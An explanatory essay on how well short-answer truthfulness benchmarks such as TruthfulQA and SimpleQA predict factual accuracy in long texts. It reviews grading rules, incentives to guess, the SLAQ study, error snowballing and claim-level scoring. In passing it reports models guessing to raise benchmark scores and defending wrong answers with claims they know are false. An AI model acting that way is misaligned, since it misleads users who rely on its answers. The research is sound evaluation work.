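# What short-answer benchmarks can and cannot predict about the truthfulness of language models in long texts, conversations and products

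## What do short-answer truthfulness benchmarks measure?

Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can answer almost any question fluently, but some of their answers are false. Researchers estimate how many using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. In a short-answer benchmark, the model answers each question in a phrase or a sentence or two, and a grader compares the reply with a reference answer. Two of the best-known are TruthfulQA, from 2021, which has questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, and SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024 and which asks about obscure facts.

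Benchmarks use short answers mainly because they are easy to grade. But people also use language models to write articles, have long arguments, and power products such as search engines. The extent to which a result on one test predicts a result in another setting is called transfer. Whether short-answer scores transfer to these other uses depends first on what the scores measure.

### TruthfulQA

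*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two reasons a model can give a false answer. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 (OpenAI's model of 2020) answered 14812, when the product is 152,643. The model had not learned multiplication well enough, and a larger model should do better. Asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. It had learned its training text too well, since people often repeat this claim. *TruthfulQA* calls such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that a model makes because it is likely in the human text the model was trained on. Making a model larger should not by itself eliminate imitative falsehoods, and it might make them more common.

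TruthfulQA contains 817 questions designed to provoke false answers, with a median length of nine words. They cover 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. The researchers first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest version of GPT-3, and discarded any that the model consistently got right over several random samples. This left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more that they expected models to find difficult, but did not test these on GPT-3. A little over half of the benchmark was therefore selected because one particular model had difficulty with it.

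TruthfulQA counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, which includes "I don't know" and true remarks that are irrelevant to the question. A model that answered "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect truthfulness score. To catch this, the evaluators also score each answer for informativeness, meaning whether it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

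The 2021 results are out of date, but they show why the second score matters. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A human participant, with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question, reached 94%. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human's. Another 37% of the model's answers were true but gave little or no information. The remaining 42% were false and informative, the combination most likely to mislead someone.

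Larger models also did worse, as Lin and colleagues had predicted. In one family of open models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a small GPT-3 replied, uselessly, that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light; the largest promised seven years of bad luck. One could suspect that the filtering had simply picked out questions with odd wording that confused GPT-3. To test this, the researchers changed one to three words in each question so that it became ordinary trivia with the same form. On these controls the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores. That makes wording an unlikely culprit, though the researchers grant that subtler weaknesses are harder to exclude. (The inverse relation with size did not last. By early 2025 the highest scores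 often belonged to the most capable models, so a TruthfulQA score now partly tracks general capability.)

Some of the reference answers are open to dispute. One outside researcher saw 100 of the questions, each with a true and a false answer, and disagreed with the official choice on 7%. Evaluators also marked 6% of the answers from the human participant mentioned above as false. Lin and colleagues suspect that haste inflated both figures. Even so, small differences between models that score around 95% don't mean much, because at that level the labels may be about as unreliable as the models' answers.

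The researchers judged the answers by hand for their main results. They also trained a version of GPT-3 to grade answers, and its grades matched the human verdicts 90–96% of the time on models whose answers it had not seen in training. Researchers now usually score this kind of test with a model grader, a language model that grades whether another model's answers are correct.

### The authors' own caveat

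In their section on ethics and impact, Lin and colleagues write that they expect "some transfer" to other kinds of task. They caution that a good score does not show that a model will be equally truthful on those tasks, and they name three gaps.

TruthfulQA does not cover long-form generation, such as news articles. Long-form generation means output of a paragraph or more that makes many factual claims. A claim is a single statement that a reader can check on its own. A common measure for such texts is factual precision, the share of checked claims that evidence supports.

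The benchmark also does not cover interactive settings, such as extended chat with an adversarial human. In a multi-turn conversation, later answers depend on earlier messages, so a user's insistence, flattery or complaints can affect them, as can an early mistake. A model may also become sycophantic, fitting its answers to the user's stated views or wishes at the expense of the truth. A benchmark that asks each question in a separate, single-turn exchange cannot test for these effects.

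The last gap is between the benchmark and deployed products. The questions resemble ones that people ask, but the researchers wrote them rather than collecting them from production traffic, the requests that real users send to a deployed system. A product may also search the web and cite what it finds, which raises the issue of grounding, or whether a cited source exists and supports the claim attached to it.

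Lin and colleagues say that a TruthfulQA score may overestimate or underestimate how truthful a deployed system is. The score could be too low because the questions were chosen to trip models up, and are presumably harder than most questions a model gets in use. But the questions also cover general knowledge only shallowly, while users ask about much more specific things, so the score could be too high.

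The TruthfulQA paper concludes that strong performance on the benchmark does not imply that a model will be truthful in a specialised domain, but that poor performance does indicate a lack of robustness. Readers of leaderboards tend to miss this asymmetry. The logic seems right to me, but once most good models pass, failures become rare, and they are the informative outcome.

### A hole in the multiple-choice version

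TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, which many papers use because it avoids grading free text. Evaluators originally computed the probability the model assigned to each reference answer separately, without showing it the options together. Later users began showing all the options at once and asking the model to choose, which lets a test-taker do well without knowing anything about the questions.

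Some multiple-choice questions can be answered by comparing the options, without knowing the facts. For example, one question is what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and the options are smoking weed, drug use, smoking marijuana, and the loss of innocence in children. Only one option can be right, so two options that mean the same thing, like weed and marijuana, must both be wrong. A second rule is to pick the odd one out, because several of the false options often resemble each other. An analysis of 256 questions in late 2024 put the theoretical score of the two rules together at 79.6%, which is perhaps slightly too high after a correction to the labelling. Random guessing scores 22.4%, and GPT-4 scored 60% at its release. A rough implementation of the rules got about two thirds of the questions right using only the answer options.

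The benchmark's creators responded in January 2025 with a binary-choice version, which pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar length and form. They also checked whether models had been using hints in the answer options. If the extra options had given useful hints, capable models should have scored higher with more options, but nearly all of them scored higher with two. This is somewhat reassuring about the older results, but the check is rough. Random guessing scores 50% with two options and much less with five, so a model could benefit slightly from the hints and still score lower on the old version.

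### SimpleQA and the price of a guess

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, which measures something narrower. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The questions usually don't involve a popular misconception. A model either has learned the fact or hasn't, and if it hasn't, it can decline to answer or make something up.

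Human annotators wrote the questions, each of which had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" doesn't qualify, because both Chicago and the name of a law firm would be correct; the question has to specify which city or which company. The annotator then checked four answers from OpenAI models and kept the question only if at least one was wrong. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4. A second annotator answered each question independently, and it stayed in the benchmark only if the two annotators' answers agreed.

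A grader model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or "not attempted". A reply is correct if it contains the reference answer and does not contradict it, and incorrect if it contradicts it, even with hedging. All other replies are "not attempted", including abstentions, in which the tested model declines to give a specific answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two.

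The three grades matter because accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right, does not distinguish an abstention from a false answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with the SimpleQA results of two of the company's smaller models. The last two columns below are calculated from the first three.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of questions attempted | Right or abstained |
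|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | 74% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | 25% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but it also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The last column is close to how TruthfulQA defines truthfulness, where "I don't know" does not count against a model, and by that measure o4-mini does much worse. OpenAI illustrates the incentive to guess with a model that is asked for a birthday it doesn't know. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" always earns zero, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits ignorance.

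Wei and colleagues tried to soften this with an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *a* is the share attempted, the F-score is 2*c* / (1 + *a*). A wrong guess raises *a* and so lowers the score, but only slightly. One more attempt raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% in 2024, so any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would have raised its expected score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score still rewards some guessing, and suggest instead giving one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention and minus *p* for a wrong answer. With *p* = 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are right, and none of the models they tested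 achieved this. For the pair in the table, any penalty above roughly 0.04 points is enough to put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

The 2024 results contain a similar pair, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and declined 1%, while Claude answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35%. Their F-scores were close, at 38.4 and 35.0, but GPT-4o gave about 61 wrong answers per hundred questions and Claude gave 36. Which model is more truthful depends on how much a user minds false answers, and the benchmark's designers cannot decide that for every user.

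### Truthful, accurate, honest

A truthful model asserts nothing false, whether or not it is useful. Accuracy is how many questions a model answers correctly. A model is truthful on the questions it gets right, but it can also be very truthful and have very low accuracy if it often abstains.

Honesty depends on whether speakers believe what they say. Someone who sincerely says that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis is honest but mistaken. Honesty is much harder to test in a language model, because an evaluator would need to know what the model "really" has stored. Lin and colleagues choose not to address this problem, and they count "I don't know" as truthful even when the model might have answered correctly under another prompt.

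SimpleQA comes a little closer to measuring honesty when it tests calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. Higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models consistently claimed more confidence than their accuracy justified. The researchers also asked a model the same question 100 times, and found that answers it gave more often were more likely to be right.

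"Hallucination" usually means a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, but researchers count hallucinations in different ways. OpenAI's hallucination rate for SimpleQA is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, which is 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Counting only the questions the model attempted would give 54% for the same replies.

### SimpleQA Verified

When a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions in SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that 2.8% of the answers reflected real problems with the data, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that contradict each other. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) also found the benchmark unbalanced, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities and dates making up about a third of all answers. A model that is particularly weak on dates would therefore look worse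 at facts in general than it is.

The Google team cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled each other, balanced the topics and answer types, and dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' crawlers. They removed only 145 questions because of conflicts between sources. They also fixed the grading of numerical answers. The original grader marked 8,333 wrong as the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 because the reference answer was 8,282. The new version accepts a range around 8,282.

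Removing faulty questions made the test easier, so Haas and colleagues compensated by favouring questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got wrong. On average, the 13 models they tested scored almost the same as before. This shows how much the level of a score depends on the designers' choices. Those choices also affect some models more than others. GPT-4o, one of the three models used to select questions, lost 3.5 points of F-score.

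Model rankings also depend on how accuracy is measured. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions. It ranked ninth of the 13 models by accuracy on all questions (19.2%), but second, just ahead of GPT-5, by accuracy on the questions it attempted (54.1%).

All these scores come from models without search. When Haas and colleagues let the models use tools, they scored nearly perfectly. SimpleQA Verified therefore tests parametric knowledge, the facts a model has stored in its weights, and is a poor guide to a product that can look things up. Testers have nevertheless put SimpleQA questions to Google's AI Overviews.

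### Scores in 2026

TruthfulQA is no longer much use for comparing the best models, and Haas and colleagues describe it as saturated. Developers still publish SimpleQA results. OpenAI's figures in the table above come from its GPT-5 system card. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified had risen from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro.

The research organisation Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified independently. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page lists scores of 74% for that model, 47% for an Anthropic model also from February 2026, and 94% for the best-scoring model. With a top score this high, SimpleQA Verified may be nearing saturation, as TruthfulQA did.

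These newer figures need care because Epoch AI has changed the test's instructions. According to the notes on its *SimpleQA Verified* page, models used to receive only the question, and some declined to answer far more often than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch has added an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. Among the models it re-evaluated, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. The change allows a fairer comparison of what models know, but the test no longer shows whether a model will hold back when it doesn't know, which is a large part of what a user would want from a truthful model. Epoch also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct had been exposed to the test's contents before the evaluation.

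Other evaluators score accuracy and avoidance of hallucination separately. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, gave accuracy on its own knowledge test a weight of 8% in a composite index of June 2026, and avoidance of hallucination on the same test a weight of 4%.

### Three senses of prediction

Suppose a model gets 90% of its short answers right. The claim that this score predicts the model's truthfulness in news articles could mean any of three things.

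The claim might be about the absolute level, meaning that about 90% of the statements in the articles will also be true. This is the most demanding interpretation, and the design of the benchmarks gives little reason to expect it to hold. Their creators picked questions that existing models tended to get wrong, and Haas and colleagues deliberately adjusted the difficulty.

A weaker claim is that the model that does better on short questions will also write the more truthful articles. This is what a buyer choosing between models needs to know. The ranking can hold even when accuracy on short questions is far from accuracy in articles, and it can fail when the two are close, for instance if the better short-answer model is the one that guesses when it has to fill a page.

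Another possible claim is that a benchmark predicts the size of an improvement, such as how much better a model's articles get when a change in training raises its score by ten points. A benchmark that ranks models in the same order as the truthfulness of their articles may still fail to predict this. For example, training a model on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA could raise its score a good deal with little effect on anything else it writes, and the model might keep the same rank in both settings. The choice of score matters too. Between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, accuracy on SimpleQA fell by two points while the share of wrong answers fell by 49 points, so a forecast of false statements based on accuracy alone would have pointed in the wrong direction.

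## Why can a model get a fact right in a short answer and wrong in a long one?

A short-answer score can predict accuracy in longer texts only if the facts a model gets right when asked directly also come out right as one detail among many, and sometimes they don't. A model can give the correct date of Einstein's birth when asked for it, then fail to give that date in a paragraph about his life.

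ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ran the most direct test of this. They built a benchmark called SLAQ, in which a model answers the same factual questions one at a time and then five at once.

### The same facts, singly and together

The researchers took 600 English Wikipedia articles, half widely read and half obscure. For each article, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions and one long question that lists the same five points. For the Punic Wars, the short questions include when the first war took place and who the famous Carthaginian general was in the second. The long question is a request to discuss the wars, covering all five points. The researchers checked the 3,600 questions by hand and found errors in 77.

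The researchers tested 16 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models had 1 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size), which is small compared with commercial products. Each model answered every short question in a single sentence and answered the long question in a separate exchange. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded each fact as right or wrong in both formats.

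SLAQ has four scores. Short accuracy, *F<sub>S</sub>*, is the share of facts that are right in the short answers, and long accuracy, *F<sub>L</sub>*, is the share that are right in the long answers. Alignment is the share of facts with the same grade in both formats, whether right or wrong. Signed alignment gives +1 to a fact that is right in both, −1 to a fact that is wrong in both and 0 to a fact that is right in only one, and then takes the average. Here is an invented example, about a composer:

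| Fact requested | Short answer | Long answer | Same grade? | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | right | right | yes | +1 |
| Birthplace | right | wrong | no | 0 |
| Teacher | wrong | wrong | yes | −1 |
| First opera | wrong | wrong | yes | −1 |
| Year of death | wrong | wrong | yes | −1 |

Short accuracy is 2/5, or 40%, and long accuracy is 1/5, or 20%. Alignment is 4/5, or 80%, but three of the four matching facts are wrong in both the short and long answers. Signed alignment is (1 + 0 − 1 − 1 − 1)/5 = −0.4.

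Signed alignment is redundant because it can be calculated from the two accuracies. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, a fact's signed score is the sum of its two grades minus 1. The average is therefore *F<sub>S</sub>* + *F<sub>L</sub>* − 1 (here 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4), which is negative whenever the two accuracies average less than 50%.

### How far the formats agreed

Most of the models got 30–50% of the facts right in each format. Every model was more accurate in short answers than in long ones except the two smallest, Gemma-3 1B and Llama-3 1B, which did badly at both. Alignment between short and long answers was 73–78% for nearly every model.

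Signed alignment ranged from −0.01 to −0.51, and ul Islam and colleagues conclude that most of the agreement comes from facts the models got wrong in both formats. This is true of the weaker models but not of the best one. With alignment at about 75%, a signed score of −0.51 means that about 12% of the facts were right in both formats and 63% were wrong in both. The best model's score of −0.01 means that about 37% were right in both and 38% were wrong in both.

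The number of facts that change grade between short and long answers matters more to someone who wants to rely on short-answer scores. Suppose a model gets 45% of facts right in short answers and 40% in long ones, and 75% of facts get the same grade in both, all within the study's ranges. Then 15% of all facts are right only in the short answer and 10% are right only in the long one. The overall scores differ by just five points, but a third of the facts that the model got right in short answers are wrong in long ones.

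Some of this disagreement is probably grading error. The grader differed from a human annotator on 8% of short answers and about 5% of long ones. If those errors were unrelated, they alone would make about 12% of consistent facts look inconsistent, compared with the 22–27% observed.

### Later facts and runs of errors

In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, or about five percentage points per position. Ul Islam and colleagues suggest that each additional request adds to the load on the model.

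The decline could also come from the questions themselves. o3-mini wrote them in a fixed order from a Wikipedia article, and the researchers describe no shuffling. Such articles usually begin with the best-known facts, so the fifth question may be harder than the first. The 51.3% accuracy on the first facts hints at this, because it is higher than most of the models scored on single questions. If those facts were of average difficulty, the long format would have to have made them easier to get right. Short-answer accuracy by position would show whether the later questions are harder, but the paper gives that breakdown only for long answers.

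Omissions may also contribute to the gap between short and long answers. The grader is instructed to score a fact zero if the long answer does not address it, and the prompt asked the models to be clear and concise. A model that gets four points right and leaves out the fifth has given an incomplete answer, but it has said nothing false, so it is still truthful in TruthfulQA's sense.

The researchers also found that right and wrong answers came in runs, which they call momentum. The table below compares their figures with those of an invented model that has no momentum because each of its answers is independent of the last. The invented model gets 60% of facts right on well-known topics and 20% on obscure ones, and it covers equally many of each.

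| What came just before | Next fact right, in SLAQ | Next fact right, invented model |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 30% | 33% |
| Four right answers in a row | 57% | 60% |
| A right answer | 45% | 50% |
| Three wrong answers in a row | 24% | 24% |

The invented model reproduces the pattern closely. Four right answers in a row are a sign that the topic is well known, so the fifth is likely to be right too. Since half of SLAQ's topics are deliberately obscure, the runs are weak evidence that one error causes the next.

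### Inside the models

Ul Islam and colleagues tested whether four of the smaller Qwen models use different components for short and long answers. They switched off one component at a time and measured how much this reduced the model's score for each word of the answer. They then added components to a set, most important first, until the set recovered 90% of the original score, and compared the set for the short answer with the set for the long one.

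They did this for 240 facts, half of them right in both formats and half right in only one. On average, the two sets shared 31.6% of their components when both answers were right and 27.2% when one was wrong. A simple statistical classifier that used six such similarity measures could tell the two groups apart 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper's abstract says 78%.)

This correlation between similar processing and consistent answers does not show that different processing caused the errors. When one of the two answers is wrong, the model has usually written different words, which probably depend on somewhat different components anyway. The method also needs both answers, so users can't use it to predict which facts the model will get wrong in a long text.

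### What could make long answers worse

A longer text is more likely to contain an error even if each claim is as likely to be right as in a short one. If each claim is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *t* claims are all right with probability *p<sup>t</sup>*. At 95% per claim, a text with 20 claims is free of errors only 36% of the time. But on average 95% of its claims are still right, so this arithmetic can't explain why that share falls in longer texts. The four main possible explanations are that early errors commit the model to further errors, several requests at once overload it, the growing text distracts it, or it runs out of well-known facts.

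Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested all of these except the load of several requests. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, and an automatic checker looked up each claim on Wikipedia and, if necessary, through Google. The share of claims it could support fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as a virus, the share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The checker counted unsupported claims as errors, which may exaggerate the decline, since longer texts probably contain more details that are true but hard to confirm.

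### Errors that lead to more errors

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token is based partly on what it has already written. Once it has made a false statement, the most plausible continuation may be one that agrees with that statement.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that a model can justify a wrong answer with claims that it recognises as false when asked about them separately. They put 1,500 yes/no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, asking whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before any reasoning. That answer was often wrong, and they then invented a justification for it. GPT-4 said that 9677 was not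 prime because it equals 13 × 745, but when asked separately it correctly said that 13 is not a factor. In a new conversation, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its false justifications as wrong, and ChatGPT recognised 67%.

A model can write a false claim that it would reject if asked about it directly, and a short-answer test would miss this kind of failure. But Zhang and colleagues chose questions that a model can't reliably answer in one step, and the models made the false claims in defence of an answer. Most sentences in a biography don't have to defend the previous one, and the researchers only hypothesise that the same thing happens in open-ended text. Asking the models to think step by step also removed most of the wrong answers, although nearly all of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still came with a false claim that it would reject if asked directly.

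Zhao and colleagues looked for snowballing in GPT-4o's biographies in two ways. They first measured whether unsupported claims clustered within a text. The correlation between adjacent claims was about 0.1, and it was close to zero for claims further apart. Each claim is compared with the average for its own biography, so the correlation, unlike SLAQ's runs, is not inflated by some subjects being harder than others.

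They also deliberately put an error in the first sentence, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let GPT-4o continue. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. This is good evidence that a wrong date does little harm, but weaker evidence about errors that matter to the rest of the story, such as the wrong profession.

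Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that in long answers by open models, an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest model he compared and 1.71 times as likely in the largest. The ratio stayed above 1 when he controlled for the difficulty of the topic by looking only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. This control is only partial, because mixed answers range from those with a single unsupported claim to those with a single supported one.

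The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. If 9% of claims are unsupported, a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring claims means that a claim has about an 18% chance of being unsupported when the one before it is unsupported, more than double the roughly 8% chance when the one before it is supported. Zhao and colleagues call the effect weak because it fades after one claim and adds little to the total number of errors, which seems fair for GPT-4o.

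Chakrabarti also intervened after the first unsupported claim, using a stronger model to steer the weaker one away from words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. He takes this as proof that errors cause more errors. It is stronger evidence than a correlation, but some of the improvement may come from information the stronger model supplied about the subject.

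### Several requests and growing context

The load explanation fits SLAQ's small models better than it fits larger ones. In *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* (2024), GPT-3.5's accuracy at classifying sentences fell from 84.2% to 79.6% when it got five at once, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.4%. Position had no obvious effect. Mixing reasoning problems from different sources did consistently lower performance, even with five or fewer problems, but SLAQ's five questions are all about one topic.

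Newer models can handle many more items in one prompt. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports that performance declines gradually as the number of items grows, drops noticeably in every model above 200 items, and nearly collapses above 1,000. The order of the items made little difference. These tasks mostly involve processing material in the prompt, though, and recalling five facts may be different. *ListQA* (2026) tests factual recall by comparing questions about one aspect of a subject with questions about several. Some model families were about as accurate on both, while others were less accurate when asked about several aspects.

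Growing context is a poor explanation for the SLAQ results, since an answer to five short questions is only a few sentences long. Zhao and colleagues also found evidence against it in the response-length study, where they had GPT-4o write about a person's early life at various lengths and then write 200 words about the person's career. Precision in the career section was 92.5% after about 100 words on early life and 92.3% after about 400.

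Context length and the number of earlier errors normally grow together, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated their effects in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. They rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen proportion of errors. With an error-free history, open models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had declined. Even the large models did worse when the history contained errors.

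The errors did not affect Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Since the researchers supplied every number, the experiment tested how well models carry out instructions rather than how well they recall facts. But it suggests that snowballing depends on how a model works through an answer, and that results from models without thinking may not apply to models with it.

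### Running out of well-known facts

Zhao and colleagues favour the last explanation, which they call facts exhaustion. In a short biography, a model can stick to what it has learned well. To fill 500 words, it has to add details it has learned less well, and more of those are false.

To test this, they kept each answer at about 400 words and changed how many topics it covered. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words about a person's early life and, in a separate answer, 400 words about their career. In the other, it wrote 200 words on each topic in a single answer. Precision was 86.0% when each answer covered one topic and 88.3% when it covered two. The other pairs of topics gave similar gains, the largest being 2.9 points. Covering two topics is also a slightly heavier load, so an overload effect should have lowered precision in the two-topic answers.

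The experiment covers one model and one kind of text, and nobody directly observed GPT-4o running low on facts it knew. But the explanation is simple, and it accounts for a large difference between formats. GPT-4o answered only 38% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, while about 94% of the claims in its short biographies had support. SimpleQA's designers chose obscure facts, whereas the model largely chooses which facts to mention in a biography. The subjects also differ, so the two figures don't measure the same knowledge, but they show that a short-answer score can greatly underestimate the accuracy of a longer text.

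Facts exhaustion can't work in quite this way in SLAQ, because the question determines which facts the answer must cover. But if o3-mini began with the best-known facts in each article, the result would look much the same, mostly because the later facts would be harder rather than because of their place in the answer.

### Do larger models have the same problem?

As of October 2026, no study appears to have repeated SLAQ on the most capable models. The SLAQ paper suggests that 73–78% alignment is an intrinsic property of modern language models, but the models it tested had only 1 to 12 billion parameters, a range too narrow to support that claim.

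Chakrabarti tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and argues that larger models are less reliable because their answers deteriorate more from beginning to end. On a set of open-ended questions, the share of unsupported claims rose from 63% to about 72% in the smallest Qwen3 model's answers, a relative increase of 14%. In the largest model's answers it rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%, but the largest model was still much more accurate throughout. Later claims may also be about more obscure facts, and these figures don't separate that effect from snowballing.

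The best evidence on frontier models comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers first gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. With this text, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could produce 95–98% of the facts. The researchers then asked about the same facts without the text. These models failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking.

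The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks with the original text, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions without the text. Two of those questions reversed the fact, asking for instance which band played its first show at a certain club instead of where the band played its first show. Even so, the gap between stored and known facts was much larger for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall 85% of the stored facts from popular pages and 63% of those from unpopular ones.

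Here the surrounding text helped, which is the reverse of SLAQ's main result. A short question may therefore miss facts that a model would get right in the middle of a suitable paragraph. (The paragraphs in this experiment were accurate and written by people, whereas in a long answer the model has to rely on its own.)

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compares complex questions asked directly with the same questions broken into steps. Breaking them up made smaller models substantially more accurate, but it helped frontier models little and sometimes made them less accurate. If this carries over to SLAQ, the advantage of single questions should shrink in larger models. Those models might still be inconsistent, though. On MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several linked facts, even the most accurate models were consistent across the different ways of asking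 only 59.7% of the time.

Running SLAQ on a frontier model would be fairly easy, since the questions already exist and cost $18.57 to generate. A useful replication would shuffle the order of the five requests, count omissions separately from false claims, and test each model with and without thinking.

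## How is truthfulness scored in a long text?

In SLAQ, the researchers decided in advance which five facts each long answer had to contain, so the grader knew what to look for. An ordinary biography or article comes with no such list, so an evaluator first has to work out what the text claims. Grading whole sentences as true or false is too crude, because a sentence can be partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

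Their solution was to split the text into short claims, check each one against a trusted source, and report the share that the source supports. Most later methods use the same procedure with some steps changed. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues (a different Wei from the one behind SimpleQA) released LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that GPT-4 wrote to elicit long factual answers, and an automatic checker called SAFE. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapted the approach to texts that mix facts with opinions, advice and other material that nobody can check.

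| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | One piece of information per claim | As FActScore, then rewrite each claim to stand alone | One event or state per claim, with the details needed to check it |
| Filter | Human annotators remove irrelevant claims | A model removes claims it judges irrelevant | The model extracts only claims that someone could check |
| Find evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search, five queries per claim by default | Google Search, one query per claim |
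| Aggregate | Factual precision | F1@K | F1@K |

### Splitting the text into claims

Splitting a text into small claims makes errors easy to locate, but it can count one fact several times. For example, from a passage on Longwood House, SAFE extracted the claims that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

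*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran several methods on the same 380 answers, which averaged 465 words. SAFE extracted 94 claims per answer, VeriScore 34, and FaStFact, a cheaper method from 2025, 17. The number of claims found in a text therefore depends partly on the method.

Small claims can also lose the context that made them true. One answer said that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE extracted the claim about the drop without the condition. In *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators read 451 claims that SAFE's splitter had extracted from answers to real users' prompts and judged 12.7% of them incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition. The splitter also missed an average of 1.24 causal or temporal relations per answer.

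Larger claims keep their context, but one wrong detail can fail the whole claim. VeriScore would treat "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" as one claim, so a wrong year would fail it just as a wrong population would. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives partial credit by scoring the core fact and each qualifier separately. On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores correlated with human scores at 0.89–0.91 and were off by about 8 points on average, compared with 0.88–0.89 and about 9 points for VeriScore. The human scores used FActScore's small claims, which probably favours TriQua because it also counts small units. The choice between these two ways of splitting text seems to matter little, at least for biographies.

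### Dropping what cannot be checked

FActScore tests its metric on biographies, where nearly every sentence states a fact. Other texts contain jokes, comparisons and personal stories. If a splitter extracts "My grandpa assembled a TV" as a claim, no search will support it, and the model's precision score drops even though the sentence wasn't a general statement about the world.

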